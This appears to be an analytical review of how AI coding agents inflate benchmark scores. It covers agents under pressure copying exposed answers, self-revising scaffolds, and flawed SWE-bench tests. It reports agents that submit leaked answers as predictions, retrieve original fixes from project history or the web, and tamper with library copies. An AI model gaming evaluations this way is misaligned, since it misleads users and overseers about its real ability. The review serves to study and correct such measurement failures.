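| Friendly | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Firm | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| Insistent (used in the main experiment) | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Abusive | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

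As the user's tone went from friendly to insistent, exploitation came earlier and private performance ranked lower. The paper's text puts the best private performance at firm pressure, which contradicts its table. Abuse seemed to delay exploitation, but the difference from insistence is four runs, which could easily be chance. The main experiment used the tone with the earliest exploits, so a more patient user might see an exploitation rate below 30%.

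Instructions made a larger difference. Under the default prompt, all 12 runs exploited the answers. Nine still did when the agent was asked to treat the public set as a held-out test rather than as training or tuning data. Only one did when the agent was explicitly told not to use the answers for training, tuning or prediction.

In one run with the milder wording, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that it shouldn't train on the answers, then submitted them as its predictions. Under the stricter wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a similar shortcut, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it covers only the shortcuts its author thought of. Removing the answers from the workspace would prevent this shortcut without relying on the agent to comply.

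### Whether the private score fell

The rates in the two studies are not comparable, because they count different things.

| | Kernels and contest tasks | AgentPressureBench |
|---|---|---|
| One round | An edit and a score | A user's request, up to ten actions and a score |
| Rounds per run | 100 | Up to 30 |
| Source of pressure | A search that favours high public scores | A simulated user who asks for a higher score |
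| Sign of exploitation | A public gain without a private gain | Code that uses the public answers |

The main result for the kernels is that the private score usually didn't rise. The hacking label covers kernels that didn't change training speed, slowed training or broke it. The paper doesn't give separate rates for these outcomes, so it can't show how often the user would have been better off with the original code.

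In AgentPressureBench, the effect on the private score depended on what the code did when it had no answers to copy. In the census pilot, public accuracy reached 100% while private accuracy stayed near 81%. On a task converting written Russian into its spoken form, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 on the private set both with and without the shortcut of copying answers. On a task locating characters in old Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 relied entirely on the exposed answers and scored 0.00 on the private set. The public score was perfect in all three cases, so a user who watched only that score could not have known that the Japanese program failed on new pages.

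## Agents that revise their own scaffolding

The agents in the kernel study and AgentPressureBench rewrote the code they had to deliver. Some developers apply a similar loop to the agent itself. The model's weights stay fixed, and in each round an agent edits the tools, prompts and control code of its own scaffold. A program runs the edited version on a coding benchmark, and later rounds start from the versions that score well.

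Optimising an agent's scaffolding may give better results than optimising a single program, because a better editing tool helps wherever the agent has to change a file, including outside the benchmark, whereas a stored answer raises the score on only one task. But the optimisation loop also rewards changes that only suit the benchmark's tasks, programming language or time limit. Developers distinguish the two kinds of change by testing the finished agent on tasks or models that the loop never used.

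### The first two systems

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, ran such a loop for 15 rounds for about $7,000. Their system, SICA, keeps an archive of every version and its results. The best version so far reads the archive, picks an improvement and writes it into its own code. The first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the loop soon added tools that changed selected lines.

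On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53%. The path was uneven: 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. (Fifty pass-or-fail tasks can't produce a score of 17% or 53%, so the averages must include partial credit or a different number of attempts.)

SICA chose its best version by a combined measure,

utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

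with cost and time capped at $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and the result halved if the agent ran out of time. Below those caps, saving a minute per problem was worth as much as ten points of benchmark score. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably held down the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower cost. Some of the rise may therefore consist of tasks the agent could already solve, only not in five minutes.

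The study did not test whether the gains transfer to benchmarks outside the loop, because all four of its coding benchmarks were part of it. The other three improved much less than SWE-bench. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style problems, the score rose from 65% to 71%. The 53% on SWE-bench is evidence that a loop can raise a score it measures in every round, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

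In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer much more thoroughly. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Their system replaces the proof with a benchmark score. It keeps every version that can still edit code, and any of them can be the parent of the next. A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has. Keeping every working version helped in the SWE-bench run, because a loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded two of the final agent's ancestors, which had scored below their own parents.

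Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the others was probably smaller still.

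Zhang and colleagues then moved the finished agents to new settings:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

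The top row is the best evidence of genuine improvement. That agent evolved on SWE-bench, without Polyglot, yet its Polyglot score came close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Evolving on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by 4.5 points, compared with 30 points from evolving on SWE-bench itself. A Polyglot task mostly involves writing one new file, while a SWE-bench issue may require changes to several files in an existing repository, so the Polyglot run did little to select for that kind of editing.

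The two tests with other models used SWE-bench again. They show that the changes don't depend on one model, but an agent overfitted to the SWE-bench tasks could have passed them too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold, but reached 59.5% in the evolved one. The starting scaffold, which could view and edit only whole files, probably limited its performance.

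Zhang and colleagues also evolved an agent on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. It did slightly better on Python than the agent evolved on all the languages. On the other languages, which it had not been evolved on, it did somewhat worse than that agent but still far better than the starting agent.

Some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Through revision, the evolved agents came to try a task several times and have a model choose the best result. This helps users, though it uses more compute. But comparing the agents' pass@1 scores then means comparing several attempts by the model with the starting agent's single attempt.

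### Choosing parents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at improving its own code. *Hyperagents* (2026), an extension of their system, states that the whole process depends on this assumption holding.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that an agent's own score predicts how well its descendants will do. They found only a weak link, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants. Their system therefore picks parents by the pooled results of an agent and all its descendants, a group they call a clade, after the biological term.

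Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children each pass 3 of 10. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 5. On their own scores, A leads 60% to 40%. When each agent is scored together with its descendants (its clade), A has 12 passes in 30 tests (40%) and B has 15 in 30 (50%), so B is more likely to be the next parent. The choice is partly random, to give agents with few results a chance. The system also decides separately when to create a new agent and when to test one further, so it doesn't have to spend a fixed number of tests on a weak new agent.

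After Wang and colleagues excluded the results most directly tied to the outcome, the correlation between the clade estimate and the best later score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Those correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for SICA's method.

In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40%. The new system reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30), but SICA broke down less than halfway through its budget. The new system's saving in processor time is clearer than its lead in tasks solved. It used 517 hours, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

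Pooling results makes selection less sensitive to a lucky run, but the pooled results are still benchmark scores. If an edit exploits a fault in the benchmark and every descendant inherits the edit, the whole clade scores well.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent's gains transferred to tasks outside the optimisation loop. They evolved the agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that aren't in Verified, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, or about 11 more tasks, so roughly two-thirds of the percentage-point gain carried over. The human-designed SWE-agent, running the same model, scored 39.6% on those 207 tasks, one task fewer than the evolved agent.

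The paper also reports a leading score of 27.0% on the newer SWE-bench-Live Lite. That run used a different model, and the paper gives no score for the starting agent, so the result can't show how much the evolved scaffold contributed.

### A loop that predicts the effect of its edits

By 2026 a very simple scaffold could score well. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.4 and a single tool for running shell commands. This setup solved 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified before any evolution. They ran ten rounds of evolution on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks.

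In each round, the agent attempts every task twice. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why attempts failed or succeeded. A third edits the scaffold and lists which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. Those predictions are checked against the next round's results, and the program reverses edits that didn't work. The editing agent can't change the benchmark's checker, the model or its reasoning budget, which removes the easiest ways to raise the score.

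The score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, above Codex's 71.9%. The 77.0% was the best score among ten versions, measured on the same tasks that had guided the edits, so it is probably partly due to luck.

Without further changes, the evolved scaffold scored 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that the scaffold captures general engineering experience, but such a small difference is weak evidence. A better argument is that the scaffold used 12% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Two other automatic methods, which changed only the text given to the model, scored slightly below the starting scaffold on SWE-bench and used more tokens.

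The gain carried over more clearly to other models. On Terminal-Bench 2, the scaffold raised scores by 10.1 points with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 6.3 with Qwen 3.6 Plus, 5.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 2.3 with GPT-5.4 at a lower or higher reasoning setting. But these were the same 89 tasks, so any adaptation specific to them would have carried over too. One evolved component makes the agent run a check modelled on the benchmark's evaluator before it finishes. In real work, that check could be useful or wasted effort, depending on how closely the user's needs match what the evaluator tests.

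The editing agent was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, and it anticipated about half of all improvements. Of the tasks it thought an edit might break, only 11.8% got worse, and it missed eight in nine regressions. Random guesses over all 89 tasks would have been right 6.5% of the time for fixes and 5.6% for regressions. Those rates imply that about six tasks improved and five got worse in a typical round, so regressions cancelled most of the gains.

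Different base rates explain part of the contrast. Only a failing task can be fixed, and about a quarter of the tasks were failing at any time. Guesses confined to those tasks would have been right roughly a quarter of the time, so the 33.7% for fixes is less impressive than it looks. A regression can occur in any of the other 65 or so tasks, where even a sensible guess would be right only about 8% of the time. Because each task was attempted twice, some of the changes were also due to chance, and no one could have predicted those.

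The agent bases each edit on a particular failure and a diagnosis of its cause, which identify the task the edit is meant to fix. Any harm appears in tasks that were going well, often because components interfere with one another. The evolved memory, control code and system prompt all lead the agent to recheck its work, and on long tasks the repeated checks use up its limited turns. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3% with the new memory alone and 53.3% with the full scaffold.

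### Better documentation that did not help

An improvement can hold on unseen material and still fail at its purpose. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) aimed to write descriptions of source files that would help agents fix bugs. They scored each description on fidelity. A model that couldn't see the original file rewrote the code from the description, and fidelity was the share of the file's original tests that the new code passed.

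They then had a model revise the prompt for writing descriptions, round after round, keeping a revision if it improved

mean fidelity − 0.1 × (mean length in words / 300).

The loop used three files. On two held-out files, mean fidelity rose from 0.5 to 1.0 and the descriptions got shorter. Two files are very few, but the revised prompt made sense. It required exact imports, constants and function signatures, and earlier rewrites had failed because details like these were missing.

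The benefit did not transfer to an agent that could read the code. On 58 repository issues, the agent resolved 33 with the issue text alone and 29 with a compact description added. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit. In a smaller test on 15 issues, a stronger model fixed 9 with the issue text alone, 8 with the compact description and 4 with a full-length one. Arman and Molybog found that a complete description sometimes led the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small repair.

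When the source file was hidden, agents passed 8% of the tests with the issue alone, 21% with descriptions from the original prompt and 71% with descriptions from the optimised one. The loop did produce better substitutes for missing code, but an agent that can read the code doesn't need a substitute. A description scores higher on fidelity when it restates the file more completely, while the agent would have gained more from facts that the file doesn't contain, such as the intended behaviour.

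The evidence for the negative result is weaker than Arman and Molybog suggest. They cite a positive control to show that their test could detect a benefit. In it, context retrieved from earlier tasks led to 15 fixes compared with 14, yet they treat an equally small lead for their own descriptions, 16 to 15, as no effect. On the 58 issues, the retrieved context did slightly worse than adding nothing. The test could have missed a small benefit, though a large one is unlikely.

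### Accepted updates that lower the true score

In the documentation study, the optimised measure improved while the result that mattered stayed about the same. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result that matters can also get worse in every round, even when the loop measures its score perfectly and accepts only changes that really increase it.

Their Proposition 2 concerns a benchmark with a time limit. The measured score counts the tasks an agent solves within the limit, and the true score counts the tasks it would solve with unlimited time. Suppose the benchmark has six tasks and a five-minute limit. The original agent solves all six but takes six minutes on each, so its measured score is 0. Each update then lets the agent solve one of the slow tasks within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another, even with unlimited time.

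| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With n tasks, the measured score after i updates is i and the true score is n − i. If n is even, this can continue for n/2 rounds, until the agent has lost half of what it could originally do.

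No version cheats, for example by inspecting the tests or tampering with the clock, and each one really is faster at one more task than the last. The harm goes unnoticed because the benchmark gives a slow solution and a failure the same score of zero, so turning a slow solution into a failure doesn't lower the score.

Like SpecBench's gap, the difference between the two scores is a poor measure of progress. Here it shrinks from six to zero while the agent gets worse.

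Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for the rounds, to save time, and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. With a ten-minute limit, the four versions above would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the decline would be obvious. This works only if the developer keeps the old versions and runs them under the longer limit too, because a score of 3 for the latest version shows a decline only when compared with earlier scores. A task that needs longer than the new limit still counts as a failure, so the same problem can recur at that limit. It is an open question how fast the loss could grow if the search adapted to the timetable of longer evaluations.

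The proposition shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. Moser and colleagues chose the updates to produce the decline, and an ordinary search need not break a slow task each time it speeds up another. Some slow solutions are also not worth keeping. For a user who needs an answer within five minutes, the measured score is the right one and the third update is the best version.

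However, the necessary conditions do exist in real loops. SICA had a five-minute limit and rewarded speed directly, so an edit that made it give up early on long problems could have raised its utility. Robeyns and colleagues report no run with a longer limit, so it is unclear whether SICA lost any slow solutions. Lin and colleagues fitted their scaffold's step budget and one-hour limit to one reasoning setting of GPT-5.4. At a higher setting, more attempts ran out of time, which they suggest is one reason the gain was smaller.

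### Blind spots that two benchmarks share

A longer time limit exposes errors that come from the clock. A second benchmark can expose others, but only if it doesn't make the same ones. To see why, write the scores on benchmarks A and B as

A = quality + shared error + A's own error,
B = quality + shared error + B's own error.

Suppose a loop optimises score A alone, and score B also rises by more than chance would explain. The error specific to A can't have caused B's rise, because it doesn't affect B. Either quality has improved or the error shared by both scores has grown, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

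SWE-bench, Polyglot and Terminal-Bench 2 all score finished work by running automatic checks. If an evolved agent copied blocks of code instead of reusing functions, or dropped validation that no test exercises, all three scores could stay the same or rise. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite have even more in common, since both draw on the same collection of Python issues and share any defects in its tests. In the extreme case, Arman and Molybog scored their held-out files with exactly the same measure as their training files, so the whole difference between fidelity and usefulness was an error common to both sets of scores.

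A failure to transfer is also ambiguous. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained little on SWE-bench, but it may have become better at a different kind of task. The descriptions were a real improvement for an agent without the source.

Many rounds on one benchmark probably still produced some real improvement in the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel results. Line-by-line editing is useful in nearly any repository, and a shared error seems unlikely to explain a doubled score on Polyglot. The evidence of improvement is weaker where the starting scaffold was already good and the gain on new tasks was small, as with Lin and colleagues' two extra issues. In such cases, having programmers review the agent's patches from before and after would add more than a second set of automatic tests, since programmers could notice copied code and missing validation that neither set of tests checks for.

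## SWE-bench as a target for a whole industry

The self-revising agents competed on SWE-bench inside a single developer's loop. The AI industry has run a slower loop on the same benchmark, with each model release as a round. A developer trains a model, publishes its score and compares it with competitors' scores while preparing the next model. The scores influence which models developers promote and customers buy, although no single program decides which version survives.

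SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of resolved GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits a patch without seeing the tests. The patch must then pass every test in two groups. The first group fails on the old code and checks whether the patch fixes the issue. The second passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

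The tests for the fix usually come from the change that originally resolved the issue. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different but correct patch can fail. Some issue descriptions were also too vague, and some tests failed only because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented this subset as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues.

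*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic soon put SWE-bench Verified scores beside their other main results in release notes. It also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. By February 2026 the best Verified score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI then stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

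### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and memorised answers as the reasons. To check the tests, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138.

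In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

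OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found flaws in 82, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the full set. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed, a common misreading. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model struggled with them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, though unlikely to be zero.

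Aggarwal and Hu estimate that 23% of problems in the whole set have tests that would reject some reasonable correct fix. They had two language models read each problem's description and tests, and flagged the problem only if both models thought its tests were too strict in this way. On problems with known labels, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Nearly all top agents solve the sound problems used in that check, so false alarms may be more common on hard but fair problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where the research organisation publishes its own runs, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

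### How flawed tasks affect a high score

Overly strict tests lower scores, and they matter more as agents improve. An agent that solves 30% of the tasks fails mostly for ordinary reasons. An agent that solves 80% has solved most of the sound tasks, and many of its remaining failures are on flawed ones. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents solved. A developer trying to improve on 80% therefore competes largely on details that the issues don't state. Small leads mean little at this level, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an audit of 254 public submissions, concludes that the leaderboard can no longer rank its top entries.

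An agent that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But agents can solve some of them by guessing an unstated name, following the project's conventions or using information about how the project later solved the problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and the top 30 agents solve 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. A score slightly above 83.6% therefore doesn't prove cheating. To score 95%, however, an agent would have to solve at least 57 of the 82, and a buyer would have good reason to ask where it got information about what the tests required.

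Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks. Of 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% then passed, and counting them as correct would raise the top agents' scores by up to 12 points. Some of the newly passing patches are probably wrong, because 29% of failed patches on unflagged tasks also passed when the model loosened those tests.

Weak tests cause the opposite error by accepting incorrect patches. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the top agents' previously accepted patches. These agents scored about 75% on average, so rejecting those patches would lower the average by about 15 points. The two errors may largely cancel in the total score, but the tests still misjudge many individual patches.

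### Fixes that models remember

One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only` that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling in its recorded reasoning that the parameter was added around version 4.1. This knowledge could have come from Django's release notes without training on the benchmark, but it wouldn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

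To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short piece of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the fix with its exact line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the models, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

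This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the fixes in training, but it doesn't show how much their scores depended on having seen them. OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks each model remembered, and a model may recall a fix that it could also have worked out. Earlier research summarised in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) found that models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time for material in their training data and up to 53% for outside files. Memory appears to help, but models can often guess the path without it.

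The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source rivals. But OpenAI listed its own model among the contaminated ones, and Aggarwal and Hu's results support OpenAI's findings about the tests.

### The same course on SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had built it from 1,865 longer problems in 41 repositories and made 731 of the problems public (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The public code carries licences such as the GPL, which the team hoped would discourage AI companies from training on it (Scale Labs, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public problems, and eight months later the best score was 80.3%.

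Some of that rise may come from better scaffolds. Deng and colleagues ran all models in the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a 25% gap between GPT-5's results in OpenAI's Codex and in a plain terminal scaffold, so the starting score might have been noticeably higher with a scaffold that suited the model.

In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and past attempts. Agents built on Codex then investigated each flagged task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave 249 (34.1%).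 Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

The faults fall into four kinds:

| Fault | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated details of implementation | Lowers them |
| The description omits requirements that the tests enforce | Lowers them |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
| Tests cover too little of the requested feature | Raises them |

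The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task with a misleading description, which asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

The engineers judged weak coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. In the remaining faulty tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, the main fault works against the agent. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 75%, yet the best score was 80.3%. By this count, that model passed at least about 36 tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made it fail. Good guesses could explain some of these passes, but so could knowledge of the original fix.

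The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the audit came out in the same week as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next model. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so other researchers can't check its decisions.

### Closing off the web and the project's history

Agents can sometimes look up a fix instead of remembering it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark. The audit found that Pro's containers included each project's full version history, including the original fix. Agents with web access could also find the fix on GitHub.

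Cursor's audit found more of this behaviour in newer models and also measured its effect on scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared the usual set-up with one that removed the history and blocked web access except to listed package registries. SWE-bench Multilingual is a related set of issues in several programming languages.

| Benchmark and model | Access open | Access closed | Difference (points) |
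|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the Multilingual score rose by 14.8 points when the models had access to the web and project history, but by only 6.0 points when they did not. About 60% of the apparent progress between those two models therefore depended on that access. Composer 2.5 also ranked ahead of GPT-5.5 with access but behind it without.

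A model that looks up an answer may still have been able to solve the task. Jain's auditing agent found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on Pro, or about 400 tasks. With access to the fixes closed, the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks, which suggests that it could have solved roughly three-quarters of the 400 without help. In a similar finding by Scale's team, a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

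The drop in score only approximates how much agents look up answers. Blocking the web also removes documentation that an agent might use legitimately, which makes the effect look larger. But some routes to the answer may remain open. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* records that newer models, including GPT-5.6, sometimes searched the source files of installed packages when they couldn't use the local version history. Jain also saw more attempts to look up answers when the prompt included instructions to keep working without stopping.

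Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, so it benefits from doubts about public ones. But it also published a result that reflects badly on its own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop on Pro. CAIS's results also agree with Jain's on older models. With project history and GitHub blocked, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on Pro and Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, while Anthropic reported 53.4% and 51.6%.

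### A repaired benchmark

In October 2026 Scale AI and Reflection AI released a new version of the public set, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Together these are 66% of the set, far more than OpenAI's 30%, partly because the count includes any edit specific to a task, even one that only limited the grader to the relevant tests. By the paper's classification, 403 of the 480 tasks had faults of a kind that makes correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that made them too easy. When an engineer changed a description, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text.

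They also blocked all network access except the connection to the model, and graded each patch in a fresh container. Under the old procedure, a scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". Some real agents that couldn't download a fix had tampered with the stored copies of libraries instead.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. These models can't have downloaded the fixes during the test, so a model can score very highly without looking them up. The results also suggest that faulty tasks had been lowering scores.

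The scores may still overstate ability. One of the audits looked for faulty tasks among the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so tasks that those models failed were more likely to be repaired or removed. That can't explain the result for Kimi K3, which wasn't used in the audit. But all the tasks come from public projects, and blocking network access doesn't remove anything a model learned in training.

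### A replaced benchmark

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index with Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that it dropped Pro because models were copying solutions from project histories. After the switch, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

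The agent had not changed. It had scored only 31 on the Pro component, and if the index weighted its three components equally, as it does now, an 11-point rise means it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on Pro. GPT models gained less from lookup in Jain's tests, so removing a benchmark that rewarded it may have helped them. But the two benchmarks also contain different tasks, and the index had used a hard subset of Pro, so we can't tell from the change in ranking how much lookup had distorted the old one.

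According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis used DeepSWE until October, then switched to FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, and in November to a second version of it. The benchmark's 132 tasks are private. Agents may use the internet, but an attempt scores zero if checks show that the agent looked up the original solution.

Private tasks make memorisation and lookup harder, but outsiders can't inspect them for faulty tests. Ganhotra raises the same objection to the internal benchmarks that developers now quote in announcements, such as the one on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for its predecessor. He proposes that every published score come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests check and what the evaluator did about leaks.

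### Four explanations of a rising score

A model's score can rise because it programs better, remembers more of the fixes, looks them up during the test, or has become better at satisfying the tests' quirks. Lookup is the best measured of these. It accounts for about 9 of the 15 points gained between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, and the other three explanations together account for the remaining 6. The proportions must differ in other comparisons, since lookup made almost no difference to Opus 4.6's score.

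There is also good evidence that recent models have real skill on unfamiliar problems. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the company's own, mostly private code, so models are unlikely to have seen the fixes. Opus 5 solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts, running in Snowflake's own agent, which the company has an interest in promoting. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested models on 100 newly written tasks with sealed solutions. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 only 46.5%, although Fable had been slightly ahead of Astra on the repaired Pro set. Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models and gave partial credit, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Neither study tested a series of older models, so they don't show how much of the rise in SWE-bench scores was genuine.

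An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to separating skill from memory, though its agents had to find bugs, not fix them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the researchers first asked each model about 21 known bugs without showing it the code. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 newer ones. There were nine bugs that no model recalled.

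| Model | Found among the 9 that no model recalled | Found among the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 5 | 10 |

The newer models improved even where memory didn't obviously help. Mythos 5.2 also had a higher success rate on the other 12 bugs, perhaps because it remembered them or because they were easier. The numbers are small, and a model may have learned something about a bug that it can't recall when asked. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for successive models on SWE-bench.

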